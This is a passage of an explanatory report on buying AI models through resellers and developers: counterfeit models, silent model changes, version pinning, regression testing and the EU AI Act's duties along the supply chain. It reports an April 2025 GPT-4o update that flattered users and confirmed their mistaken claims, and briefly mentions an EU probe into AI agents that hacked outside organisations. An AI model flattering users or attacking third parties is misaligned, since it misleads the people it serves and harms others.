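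Intent matters for a fraud claim, but a customer doesn't have to prove it for breach of contract or negligent misrepresentation. For those claims, a failed fingerprint test, a failed statistical test and a sharp drop in quality would probably be enough to start a case and ask the court to order disclosure. After that, the statistics would matter much less than the reseller's records. A reseller that really bought GPT-5 from OpenAI should have invoices and request logs, and one that can't produce them will have trouble explaining why.

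The harder problem is finding someone to sue and recovering enough to justify the suit. Most of the 17 services took payment into an individual's Alipay or WeChat account. If the small firm paid such a reseller $6,000 over a year for model access worth $1,000, its direct loss is $5,000, and an expert witness might charge more than that.

The firm would do better to test the model before it buys. Zhang and colleagues recommend at least 24 fingerprint questions, a statistical comparison and three separate sessions on a benchmark, then small repeat checks every day or every few thousand requests. The repeat checks matter because a reseller can change models after passing a test. The firm should save the results, including the raw answers, because it can't collect them again if the reseller closes. Buying from the developer or an authorised host avoids most of this work, although a genuine provider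 can also change a model without telling customers.

### Who is wronged

A reseller that sells one model under another's name most directly wrongs the deployer, who paid for something it didn't get. Service E labelled some of its offerings as reverse-engineered or reduced in quality, and the researchers tested only the ones it labelled as official. If those ran something else, the label was false and E can't say that buyers knew what they were getting.

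The deployer may then wrong its own customers by repeating the false name. If the small firm told a shop that its assistant ran on GPT-5, the shop can claim against the firm for breach of contract, even if the reseller fooled the firm. The firm's innocence would help it against an accusation of fraud, but would help against a claim of carelessness only if the firm had made reasonable checks. That would be harder to argue if it had bought a famous model at a steep discount from an anonymous seller.

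A reseller that passes off another model as the developer's also harms the developer, because users who get bad answers will blame the company whose name they saw. Trade mark law in most countries lets a company act against someone who sells other goods under its mark. If the reseller supplies the genuine model without permission, the deployer gets the model it paid for, but the reseller has probably broken the developer's terms. The developer can then cut off the reseller's account, which would stop the deployer's assistant from working.

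An omission wrongs a buyer who would have decided differently with the missing information. Consumers have more protection than business buyers. The Italian authority could investigate Nova partly because EU law forbids businesses from leaving out information that an average consumer needs to choose. Under English law, a seller generally has no duty to volunteer facts to another business, but it must not tell a half-truth that creates a false impression. Most customers would seem to have a weak claim that Cursor's reference to its own "continued pretraining" was a half-truth, since the phrase was accurate and implied that a base model existed. The contractor that had promised a bank to avoid Chinese models would have a better argument if it had asked Cursor about the model's origin and received an evasive answer.

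Lawful rebranding normally wrongs nobody. Supermarkets sell biscuits from well-known factories under the supermarket's own brand, and shoppers judge the biscuits rather than the factory. Moonshot allowed Cursor to build Composer 2 on Kimi, and Cursor's customers could try Composer 2 before relying on it. Sometimes the deployer's contract requires silence about the model's origin, as OpenAI's May 2025 terms did.

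The small firm can therefore call its assistant whatever it likes and leave the model's name off its web page, but it can't claim to have trained the model. If a shop asks which model the firm uses, the firm can decline to answer or get permission to disclose it, but it can't give a false name.

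## When the model changes without notice

Buying directly from the developer protects the small firm from a reseller's counterfeit, but the genuine model can change too. Suppose that in June 2025 the firm built its assistant on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and tested it with 1,000 questions about refunds. The assistant got 20 wrong, or 2%. The firm then promised shops that the assistant would get no more than 3% of refund questions wrong.

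A silent change could break that promise. This is a change in a model, or in how a company serves it, that customers don't hear about beforehand. The usual protection is version pinning, or requesting a fixed, dated version of a model instead of the latest one, but pinning would not have protected the firm that August.

### Three faults in Claude

In 2025 many users complained for weeks about Claude's answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September, traced the complaints to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the model.

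| Fault | Dates in 2025 | Anthropic's own service | Cloud hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | From 5 August; Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | Amazon Bedrock: 0.18% at the peak. Google: under 0.0004% |
| A bad configuration produced stray characters and broken code | 25 August to 2 September | Some requests to Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Not affected |
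| A compiler fault disrupted the choice of words | From 25 August; Anthropic removed the change on 4 and 12 September | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | Not affected |

The routing fault sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. It was minor until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread work between servers made it far more common. It was at its worst during one hour on 31 August. Routing was "sticky", so if a user's first message went to the wrong server, the next ones probably did too. One shopper could therefore have received poor answers throughout a conversation while the others noticed nothing.

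A firm that bought the same model through Amazon Bedrock would have had a much smaller share of its requests misrouted. At the peak, the share on Anthropic's own service was almost 90 times the share on Bedrock. But Anthropic was still rolling out the fix on Bedrock when it published its report.

The compiler fault came from a mismatch in numerical precision. Anthropic's models calculated the probability of each possible next token as a 16-bit number, which keeps only two or three significant digits. The compiler, which translates code for Google's TPU chips, turned some steps into more precise 32-bit calculations. In 16 bits, probabilities of 0.4012 and 0.4008 both become about 0.4004, so two tokens could be tied in one step but not in another. As a result, the software sometimes dropped the most likely token.

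Anthropic had worked around this problem in December 2024. In late August 2025 it removed the workaround, thinking it had fixed the cause, and this exposed another fault in a shortcut for finding the likeliest tokens quickly. The shortcut failed only for some models and some batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together), so the same question could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic replaced the shortcut with an exact method, which could itself slightly change the answers, and warned that in rare cases customers might need to adjust their settings.

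Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, and had tried its changes on small groups first. It missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the benchmark scores barely changed. Customers want privacy as well as steady quality, but Anthropic's privacy rules also limited when engineers could read users' conversations, which made it harder to find the bad ones.

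Outsiders can't check Anthropic's percentages, and Anthropic didn't publish any for the other two faults. It denied ever lowering quality because of demand or server load. Anthropic's account is detailed and unflattering enough to be fairly credible.

Customers learned about the faults in stages. Anthropic first admitted that a failed software rollout had degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours in late August. Willison thought the admission was notable because complaints that a model has got worse often turn out to be unfounded, and because Anthropic had emphasised that it doesn't change a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, without changing the version number. A notice that Willison (2025) reproduced on 9 September covered two faults, including one in Sonnet 4. Three days later, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) added Opus 3 to the list of affected models.

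### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI changed the weights of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version's responses flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's flattery to a combination of changes that had each looked useful. During one stage of training, OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more answers that score highly. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of the score that had been limiting flattery.

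The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users, but some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery, and it trusted the positive results over the testers' unease. It later described this as "the wrong call". It also hadn't announced the update in advance, because it expected the effects to be subtle. OpenAI had already made several major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness without changing the model's name.

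OpenAI's account covers only ChatGPT, so it is less clear whether the update reached API customers. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) noted that developers could request a model called "chatgpt-4o-latest", which pointed to whatever version ChatGPT was using. Deployers that did so probably received the flattering version, while those that had pinned a dated version of GPT-4o should not have. The word "latest" gave deployers some warning that the model could change, and OpenAI was offering its GPT-4.1 models as a steadier alternative.

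The flattering version could have cost a shop money. If a customer writes, "I'm sure I have 90 days to return this", the assistant needs to say that the limit is 30. A model that tends to agree might confirm the 90 days, and the shop could then have to honour them. The small firm's 1,000 questions would probably not reveal this if they were all neutral, such as "How long do I have to return a coat?"

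### Changes in 2026

The best-documented incident of 2026 involved Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a decline to three changes in the software around the model:

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default "reasoning effort", which determines how long Claude thinks before it answers. It reversed this on 7 April.
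- On 26 March it tried to save money and time by clearing Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour away. A bug cleared it at every later turn as well, so Claude kept forgetting why it had done things. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April it told Claude to keep its final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. A wider set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

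Anthropic had told users about the lower effort setting in the product, but most kept the default. Human reviewers, automated checks and Anthropic's own staff all missed the forgetfulness bug, partly because two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce.

Customers were angry. Fortune (2026) reported cancelled subscriptions and quoted an AMD executive who called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic reset subscribers' usage limits, which gave them some extra use but no refund.

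The changes affected the Claude Agent SDK, a software kit that other companies use to build AI agents. Deployers that sent requests directly to Claude through the API were unaffected. A deployer using the kit depends on both Anthropic's model and software that Anthropic can change without changing the model.

In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a change in behaviour that it deliberately hid from users. It weakened the model's answers to certain requests about AI development to avoid helping other companies build powerful models. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that a user could receive a worse answer without knowing it. Anthropic had disclosed the practice in a 319-page document about the model and estimated that it would affect 0.03% of traffic.

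Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's original description of the methods, which listed rewriting the prompt, steering the model's internal activity as it runs, and fine-tuning a small set of parameters. These methods matter to anyone who relies on pinning, because a customer could have requested the same named model twice and received answers from what was effectively an altered copy the second time.

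Anthropic apologised within about a day of the launch. Willison reproduced its announcement that flagged requests would visibly go to an older model, Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the API now blocks a flagged request by default and gives a reason, but developers can choose to have another model answer it. This is much better for a deployer, because software can react to an error message but not to a secretly worse answer. The small firm's assistant would rarely have triggered the filter, though Anthropic warned of false alarms.

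OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explained that the company also rerouted some requests for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, when it suspected a cybersecurity risk. At the time, only a test version of its command-line tool showed users a message when this happened, and OpenAI planned to add the message to its other software within days. For some newer models, OpenAI may instead temporarily withdraw a customer's access and return an error code.

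A quick notice can still be too vague to act on. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI told customers in *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) that it was investigating a potential problem with one of its models. The first update listed three affected API services but didn't give the cause or the share of requests affected. A deployer couldn't tell from it whether answers were slow, missing or wrong.

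### What pinning a version fixes

| What can change | Example | Does pinning prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Yes, if the developer keeps its word |
| System prompt (standing instructions) | Claude Code, April 2026 | No; only the deployer's own instructions stay fixed |
| Default settings | Claude Code, March 2026 | No, but the deployer can often choose its own |
| Safety filters | Fable 5, June 2026 | No |
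| Routing between servers | Sonnet 4, August 2025 | No |
| Numerical precision and word choice | Haiku 3.5, August 2025 | No |
| Hardware | Claude runs on chips from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA | No |

Pinning a dated version is still worthwhile, because the weights have the widest effect on behaviour. It would have kept the firm off the flattering version of GPT-4o. But a version number identifies the model and gives little information about the hardware and software that run it. Anthropic aims for the same quality on all three kinds of chip, and the faults of August 2025 show how hard that is.

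The same model can give different answers on different hosts, even when nobody is cheating. In 2024 Gao, Liang and Guestrin ran their statistical test on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone can download. Eleven gave answers measurably different from those of the published weights. Such a difference could affect an error rate, whatever its cause.

To keep everything unchanged, the firm would have to download a model and run it on its own machines. It would then have nobody else to blame for a fault, and it would have to find and fix problems itself.

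### When a pinned version retires

Developers eventually switch off old model versions because keeping them running takes up chips. Requests for a retired model usually fail, but some hosts, including Microsoft's Azure, can instead move a customer to a newer version automatically. A firm will notice failed requests, whereas an automatic upgrade keeps its assistant running on a model the firm may never have tested.

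*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. Customers could pin either dated version, so the comparison gives some idea of how much would change for a deployer when OpenAI retired the March one, though many people took it as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

For their most famous result, the researchers, from Stanford and Berkeley, asked GPT-4 whether numbers such as 17077 were prime and told it to think step by step. In the first version of the study, all 500 numbers were prime. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critical reply, also tested 500 composite numbers (those with smaller factors). It found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". Neither could reliably tell the two apart, but because the original test used only primes,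 the change in the model's usual guess appeared as a collapse in accuracy.

In the revised study, the researchers added 500 composite numbers of their own, and accuracy still fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. Their March result differed from the critics' partly because the two groups chose different composites. More than half of all composite numbers in the study's range are even, and a model can easily rule those out as primes. The critics had removed every number with a factor below 30. The March version therefore did better than chance on ordinary numbers but poorly on hard ones.

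The critics were right that the study didn't show a loss of ability. Fine-tuning, a cheap later stage of training, can change a model's behaviour a great deal without removing the abilities it gained earlier. The June version had mostly stopped showing its working, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four. It improved on other tasks, and GPT-3.5, an older model, got much better at the prime-number questions over the same three months.

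But this distinction doesn't help a deployer much. The share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. The critics pointed out that the newer version had added text around the code, and that nobody had checked whether the code itself was worse. A programmer could easily delete the extra text, but a product that ran the answers automatically would have stopped working, as the critics acknowledged.

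Other researchers found smaller changes at the time. Chen and colleagues cite ChatLog, a project that recorded ChatGPT's responses and found that most shifts on common benchmarks were below 5%. Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 was getting worse, but thought the lack of release notes might be "the biggest story".

Companies give different amounts of notice before they retire a model. In 2025 Anthropic promised in its documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Microsoft promised 60 days for generally available OpenAI models on Azure, while Amazon promised six months for models on Bedrock. OpenAI gave developers about three months' notice before removing chatgpt-4o-latest in February 2026. In 2023 it supported dated versions for only a few months, according to the critics of the GPT-4 study.

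The small firm sells one-year subscriptions, so 60 days' notice is short. It has to test the replacement, rewrite its instructions and perhaps tell shops about a new error rate. Six months is much more comfortable, which might be reason enough for some deployers to buy through a host. None of these notice periods applies to a fault or a new safety filter.

### When the firm's error rate became false

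The August 2025 faults can be applied to the firm's promise, with one invented number. Anthropic didn't publish how much worse the misrouted answers were. Suppose a refund question had a 2% chance of a wrong answer normally and a 20% chance on the wrong server. If *s* is the share of questions that went to the wrong server, the overall error rate is:

2% × (1 − *s*) + 20% × *s* = 2% + 18% × *s*

On 5 August *s* was 0.8%, so the error rate rose only to about 2.1% and the promise held. The promise would fail once *s* passed 5.6%, which must have happened between 29 August and the worst hour on 31 August, when the error rate would have reached 4.9%. On Bedrock the error rate would never have gone above 2.04%, ignoring any other fault.

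The firm hadn't said what period the 3% in its promise covered. A shop could argue that it applied every day, while the firm could call it an average and point to the good weeks earlier. The firm wrote the promise, so a court might well prefer the shop's reading.

If the firm had relied on Anthropic's notices, it would have learned about the Sonnet 4 problem around 9 September, more than a week after the worst hour. By then Anthropic had deployed its main fix. The firm could have warned shops to check the refund advice their customers had received, but it could no longer prevent the bad advice.

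A *regression test* repeats the same test after something may have changed and compares the results. The firm could have run its 1,000 questions every night. With a true error rate of 2%, it would expect about 20 wrong answers, and an alarm set at 34 would go off by chance only about once in 400 nights. With an error rate of 4.9%, it would expect 49 wrong answers, and the alarm would almost certainly go off. A nightly test of 100 questions, with the alarm set at six wrong answers, would catch the same problem only about a third of the time and give a false alarm every couple of months.

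Even the larger test wouldn't have detected the rise to 2.1% in early August. A test that runs at three in the morning can miss a fault that peaks in the afternoon, so the firm should spread its questions over the day. It should also test how the model responds to customers who are wrong and insistent, since OpenAI missed the flattery by not testing for it. The firm should save the answers with the date and model version, as it would when testing a reseller.

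*Change notices* help with changes that the developer plans, such as the GPT-4o update. Anthropic couldn't have given advance notice of faults it didn't know about. But it opened its investigation in late August, so the firm could have had a warning several days earlier if its contract had required prompt notice of suspected quality problems. OpenAI's standard terms require notice of an update that materially reduces what the service can do. But a routing fault probably isn't an update, and OpenAI could argue that a more agreeable model does everything the old one did.

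A termination right would have let the firm leave, though a customer that pays per request can just stop sending requests. The right matters more to a company that has committed to a year's spending. Either kind of customer needs to keep a second model tested and ready, because a firm that switches hastily to an untested model may end up with a higher error rate than that of the model it left.

None of these measures would have made Anthropic pay, because its standard terms disclaim any warranty of accuracy. Its public statement that it never intentionally degrades its models wouldn't help the firm either, since these faults were accidental. The firm would have a somewhat better claim against OpenAI if it changed the weights of a dated version, because OpenAI warrants that its services match their documentation. If the documentation describes dated versions as fixed, the change would break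 that warranty.

The firm would therefore answer to the shops alone, and should promise only what it can measure. It could say: "In June 2025 we tested the assistant on 1,000 refund questions and it got 20 wrong. We repeat the test every day, and will tell you within one working day if it gets more than 33 wrong." The first sentence will stay true even if Anthropic changes Claude, and the firm controls whether it keeps the promise in the second.

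## What the EU AI Act requires of each company in the chain

The small firm's contract with a model developer gives it little right to know what it is buying or when the model will change. In the EU, the AI Act entitles it to some of that information. The Act has applied in stages since 2025, and it covers companies outside the EU if they offer their models or AI products there.

### Providers and deployers

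So far, this report has used "deployer" for the company that offers users a product built on someone else's model. The Act usually calls that company a provider, because it develops an AI system and sells it under its own name. In the Act, a deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its work. The small firm is therefore a provider, and the shop that puts the firm's assistant on its website is a deployer.

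The Act also distinguishes models from systems. A general-purpose AI model, such as GPT-5, can do many kinds of tasks but needs other parts, such as a chat window, before most people can use it. With those parts it becomes an AI system, such as ChatGPT.

| Company | Usual role under the Act |
|---|---|
| Model developer | Provider of a general-purpose AI model |
| Host | Supplier to the companies that build on the model |
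| Reseller | Provider if it sells an app under its own name, as ScaleUp does with Nova; otherwise a distributor, importer or supplier |
| Firm that builds a product on the model | Provider of an AI system, also called a "downstream provider" |
| Business that uses the product | Deployer |
| Consumer | None |

A company can have several roles. Microsoft is a host when it sells access to Claude in Foundry and a provider when it sells Copilot. A shop that presents the assistant as its own might also be a provider, because the definition includes anyone who has a system developed and puts it into service under their own name.

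*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) justifies this division of duties partly by what each company controls and can foresee, much as BSA does.

### What a model developer must disclose

Under Article 53, a model developer must prepare information for companies that intend to build on its model, keep it up to date and make it available to them. The information must give them a good understanding of what the model can and can't do, and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. Annex XII sets the minimum content:

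- the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of system it suits
- the usage policy and the licence
- the release date and how the developer distributes the model
- the architecture and number of parameters
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the tools, software and instructions needed to build on it
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the developer selected it

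This list is more useful for connecting the model than for predicting its behaviour. It omits error rates and how long the developer stores prompts. The general duty to explain the model's limitations could cover a known weakness, such as poor results in Polish, but the developer initially decides how much to disclose.

Developers that release a model and its weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this duty unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

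The developer must also publish a summary of its training data. The Commission's template for the summary includes a question about whether the developer trained on people's interactions with the model. The small firm can compare the answer with the developer's promise not to train on customers' messages, though a "yes" might refer only to interactions with the developer's consumer chat app.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, makes these duties more precise. Developers that sign its transparency chapter agree to complete a standard form about each model and keep old versions of the form for ten years. They also agree to publish contact details that downstream companies can use, and normally to answer requests for further necessary information within 14 days. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole Code in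 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

A developer can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, but signing it doesn't prove compliance. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, notes that such codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption of conformity. The Code also isn't a contract with the small firm, so the firm can't sue a developer for taking 30 days to reply.

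### When modifying a model creates a new one

A company that trains someone else's model further can become the provider of a new model, with its own duties under Article 53. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission set the threshold for this at one third of the computing power used to train the original.

For a given model, the computing power needed for training rises roughly in proportion to the amount of text. If the developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, a company modifying it would reach the threshold at about 5 trillion. A firm that fine-tuned it on 100 million tokens of old customer conversations would need 50,000 times as much text to reach the threshold. The small firm only writes instructions and connects order records, so it hasn't modified the model.

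Many commercial developers don't publish how much computing power they used. If a company can't find out or estimate the figure, the guidelines let it use a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ calculations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

Cursor probably crossed the threshold with Composer 2. Cursor said the base model accounted for a quarter of the total computing power. If so, Cursor added three times what the base had used, which is nine times the threshold. If Composer 2 counts as a general-purpose model and Cursor offers it in the EU, Cursor has to document its own training, even though Moonshot made the base.

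The computing-power threshold is easy to apply but is a poor measure of risk, because a little fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, would also consider whether a modification creates or increases a risk. They recommend that the developer test the original model in general conditions and that the company adapting it test the new version in its intended use. A sensible way to settle a dispute over a harmful answer is to put the same question to both versions and see whether the modification caused it, but this works only until the developer retires the original.

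### Becoming the provider of a high-risk system

The Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. These include AI for choosing job applicants, assessing creditworthiness or marking exams, and AI used as a safety component in some regulated products, such as medical devices. An assistant that answers questions about parcels isn't high-risk, so the small firm mainly has to make sure shoppers know they are talking to AI.

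A company can become the provider of a high-risk system without building one. The European Commission's *Article 25* gives the amended text, under which this happens in three situations:

- The company puts its name on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract can allocate the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk.

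An employer could trigger the last of these rules by accident. Suppose a manager at the Munich furniture retailer asks Microsoft 365 Copilot to rank 80 job applicants. Microsoft sells Copilot for general office work, so the retailer may have changed its purpose and become the provider of a recruitment system. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, Schnurr (2026) thinks this is the likely result when an organisation uses a general-purpose system in a high-risk field. The retailer would then have duties that the Act's drafters designed mainly for software makers.

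The original provider, here Microsoft, stops being the provider of that system but must help the new one by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failures, and giving access for testing. It has no such duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. This is fair to a company that never wanted its product used for hiring. But the exception requires only a sentence in the terms of service, so many suppliers will probably use it.

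Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and each supplier of a model, tool, service or component to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but developers of general-purpose models are not, even if anyone can download the model. Such a developer may not know which companies have built on its model, so it is hard to see how it could sign an agreement with each one.

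A provider that buys Claude through Amazon has a contract with Amazon but perhaps none with Anthropic. Schnurr recommends that information follow the existing contracts, so Amazon would get what it needs from Anthropic and pass it on. He acknowledges that Article 25 barely covers what Anthropic would owe Amazon. But Article 53 requires Anthropic to make the Annex XII information available to companies that build on its model, whichever cloud they use.

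### The timetable and enforcement so far

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Article 53, for new models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce the rules on models; the duty to tell people they are talking to AI |
| 2 August 2027 | Article 53, for models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment |
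| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties, which had been due to start in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment. It also postponed Article 25, because the delay covers the whole section containing it. A company building a recruitment tool today can already use Article 53, but it can't yet insist on a written agreement under Article 25.

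The European Commission can fine a model developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission prefers to begin with technical discussions, according to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If these fail, it can demand access to a model, require the developer to reduce a risk, or have the model withdrawn.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model developers, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents such developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expected developers to have their documentation ready.

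The Commission doesn't appear to have fined a model developer yet, or to have announced a case about information owed to downstream companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October on the best-known investigation, in which the EU was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, noted that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents.

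In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases", according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). For companies that had built on the model, a recall would have much the same effect as an FTC order to delete it.

National authorities will enforce most of the high-risk rules, and many governments have been slow to prepare. Each member state was supposed to set up a single contact point by August 2025, but by March 2026 only eight had told the Commission about theirs, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report by 高 (2026) for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

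### A recruitment tool

Suppose a 12-person vendor in Utrecht launches a recruitment tool in January 2028. The tool scores job applications using a commercial model that the vendor accesses through the developer's API. A logistics business uses the tool to choose 20 people to interview from 400 applicants. Under the Act, the vendor is the provider of a high-risk system, and the logistics business is the deployer.

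The vendor can ask the developer for several things:

| Request | Legal basis | When the developer can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The Annex XII information | Article 53 | Where it would reveal trade secrets |
| More detail about the model's limitations | Article 53, with a 14-day target under the Code | If the vendor doesn't need it, or it is confidential |
| Test results and known failures | Written agreement under Article 25 | If no duty of the vendor depends on them |
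| Notice before the model changes | Written agreement | If the change can't affect the vendor's compliance |
| Access for testing bias and security | Written agreement | If the vendor can run the tests without special access |
| The model's weights or source code | Probably none | Almost always |

The last four rows depend on how regulators interpret Article 25, which requires only "necessary" help. Schnurr argues that each request must relate to a specific duty of the provider, and that a supplier should disclose more if its component affects the system's risks more. The second point favours the vendor, because the model processes every application and largely determines the score.

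The Act is less clear than it should be about trade secrets. Article 25 expressly protects them when a system changes provider, but the paragraph that does so doesn't mention the written agreement. The Act's introductory text addresses this omission by stating that suppliers should not have to compromise their trade secrets.

*What the vendor certifies.* The vendor must assess the tool's risks, test its accuracy and security, document how it works, and ensure that it keeps logs automatically. It must design the tool so that a person can oversee it, and give the employer instructions that include the tool's level of accuracy. The vendor also has duties about data quality, but the Act doesn't make clear how these apply to training data that only the developer has seen.

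The vendor of a recruitment tool assesses the tool itself before selling it and doesn't need an outside body's approval. It also signs an EU declaration of conformity and registers the tool in a public database. By signing, the vendor takes responsibility for the whole system, including an underlying model it can't inspect.

The employer must follow the vendor's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the tool, keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants it is using the tool.

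Suppose the developer's documents wrongly state that the model handles Polish as well as it handles Dutch, and the vendor's tool gives lower scores to CVs written in Polish. A regulator would start with the vendor, which declared that the tool complied with the Act. The vendor could point to the documents, but that would be a weak excuse, because the vendor could have tested the claim by translating 200 CVs and comparing the scores. It would have a better excuse if the false statement were about where the training data came from, which it had no way to test.

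The vendor counts as a small business, so its maximum fine is 3% of its turnover or €15 million, whichever is lower. If its turnover is €2 million, it would pay at most €60,000. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million for breaching Article 53, but none of that would go to the vendor.

The vendor would need a claim under its contract or national law to recover its own losses. If its contract contained OpenAI's May 2025 warranty, the vendor could argue that the Annex XII documents were part of the documentation the service had to match. The usual liability cap would still apply. Some countries, including Germany, also allow damages when a company breaches a law meant to protect the person harmed, but it is unsettled whether Article 53 is such a law.

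The vendor declared that the tool complied when it ran on a particular version of the model. If the developer replaces that version, the vendor must check whether the declaration is still true. The vendor must also repeat the formal assessment if the change affects compliance and the vendor hadn't planned for it in the original assessment. Article 53 requires the developer to update its documents but sets no notice period, so the vendor needs one in the written agreement. The 60 days' notice that Anthropic promised in 2025 would leave little time to retest a tool that affects people's jobs.

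Read literally, Article 25 might even make the developer the provider of the recruitment tool if the developer silently changed the model, because any third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. A regulator would probably hesitate to go that far, since the developer changed its own model and may not have known that the tool existed.

Launching earlier would have helped the vendor, because a high-risk system on the market before 2 December 2027 generally stays exempt until its design changes significantly. But if the developer then retired the model, the vendor would have to replace it, and a regulator could treat the replacement as a significant change, which would end the exemption.

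### What the Act leaves out

A rejected applicant can complain to the national authority and ask the employer to explain the tool's role in the decision, but can't claim damages under the Act. The Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make such claims easier but abandoned it in 2025. The applicant would have to seek compensation under other laws, such as the GDPR or anti-discrimination law. The new Product Liability Directive would rarely help, since it doesn't cover the loss of a job opportunity.

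The Act also leaves most marketing promises to other laws. It requires the vendor to state its tool's accuracy in the instructions, and a wrong figure can lead to fines. But if the small firm tells shops that nobody stores their messages, or that its assistant runs on a model it doesn't use, the shops must rely mainly on contract law and rules against misleading advertising.

### Whether small companies are squeezed

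A&O Shearman's *AI and accountability* (2025) warns that companies in the "squeezed middle" may have too little information, as well as too little contractual protection, when customers or regulators make demands. The Act could make this worse for the recruitment vendor, because both sides must make the written agreement and the Omnibus added fines for failing to do so. If a large developer ignores the vendor's emails, the vendor could be in breach as well.

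The reply to this criticism is that the vendor doesn't have to accept a bad supplier, since it can refuse, switch or complain. Refusing is realistic before the vendor has built anything, but afterwards it may mean giving up the product. Switching is easier than it used to be, because several developers offer capable models and have signed the Code. But the vendor would still have to retest the tool and probably repeat its assessment, and the next developer's standard terms may be no better.

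Complaining has become a more realistic option since 31 July 2026, when the European Commission published its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The vendor can use the channel to report a developer that it believes has breached Articles 53 to 55. It has to identify the developer, describe the facts and explain which rule the developer broke. This costs much less than a lawsuit. But the channel doesn't cover Article 25, and a small company may be reluctant to report a supplier that can end its contract on 30 days' notice.

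Stricter duties for developers could also backfire. Schnurr warns that developers may stop supplying high-risk products if the duties are too heavy or uncertain. The series that published his paper received support or input from Microsoft, which would benefit from narrower duties, but the concern is reasonable. He would let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless they market their product for such uses or know about and have accepted them. A developer whose usage policy permits CV screening if a person reviews the results would find it hard to deny having accepted that use.

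The criticism seems right about recruitment tools and similar products, at least until regulators show they will act against a developer that refuses to cooperate. It is weaker for the small firm, which gets the Annex XII information without having to certify the model. The AI Office can help the recruitment vendor by publishing the voluntary contract terms that Article 25 allows it to draft. These could include a notice period for model changes and a right to keep using the old version until the vendor has tested the new one. A developer could still reject the terms, but the vendor would no longer have to write them itself.

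## The US government's draft clause on contractors and their AI suppliers

The recruitment vendor in Utrecht depends on a written agreement that its model developer may refuse to sign. The US government has a similar problem when it buys products built on another company's model, because it wants to be sure that nobody trains on its data or changes the model without telling it. In 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other federal agencies buy through, tried to get this assurance with a standard clause, numbered 552.239-7001.

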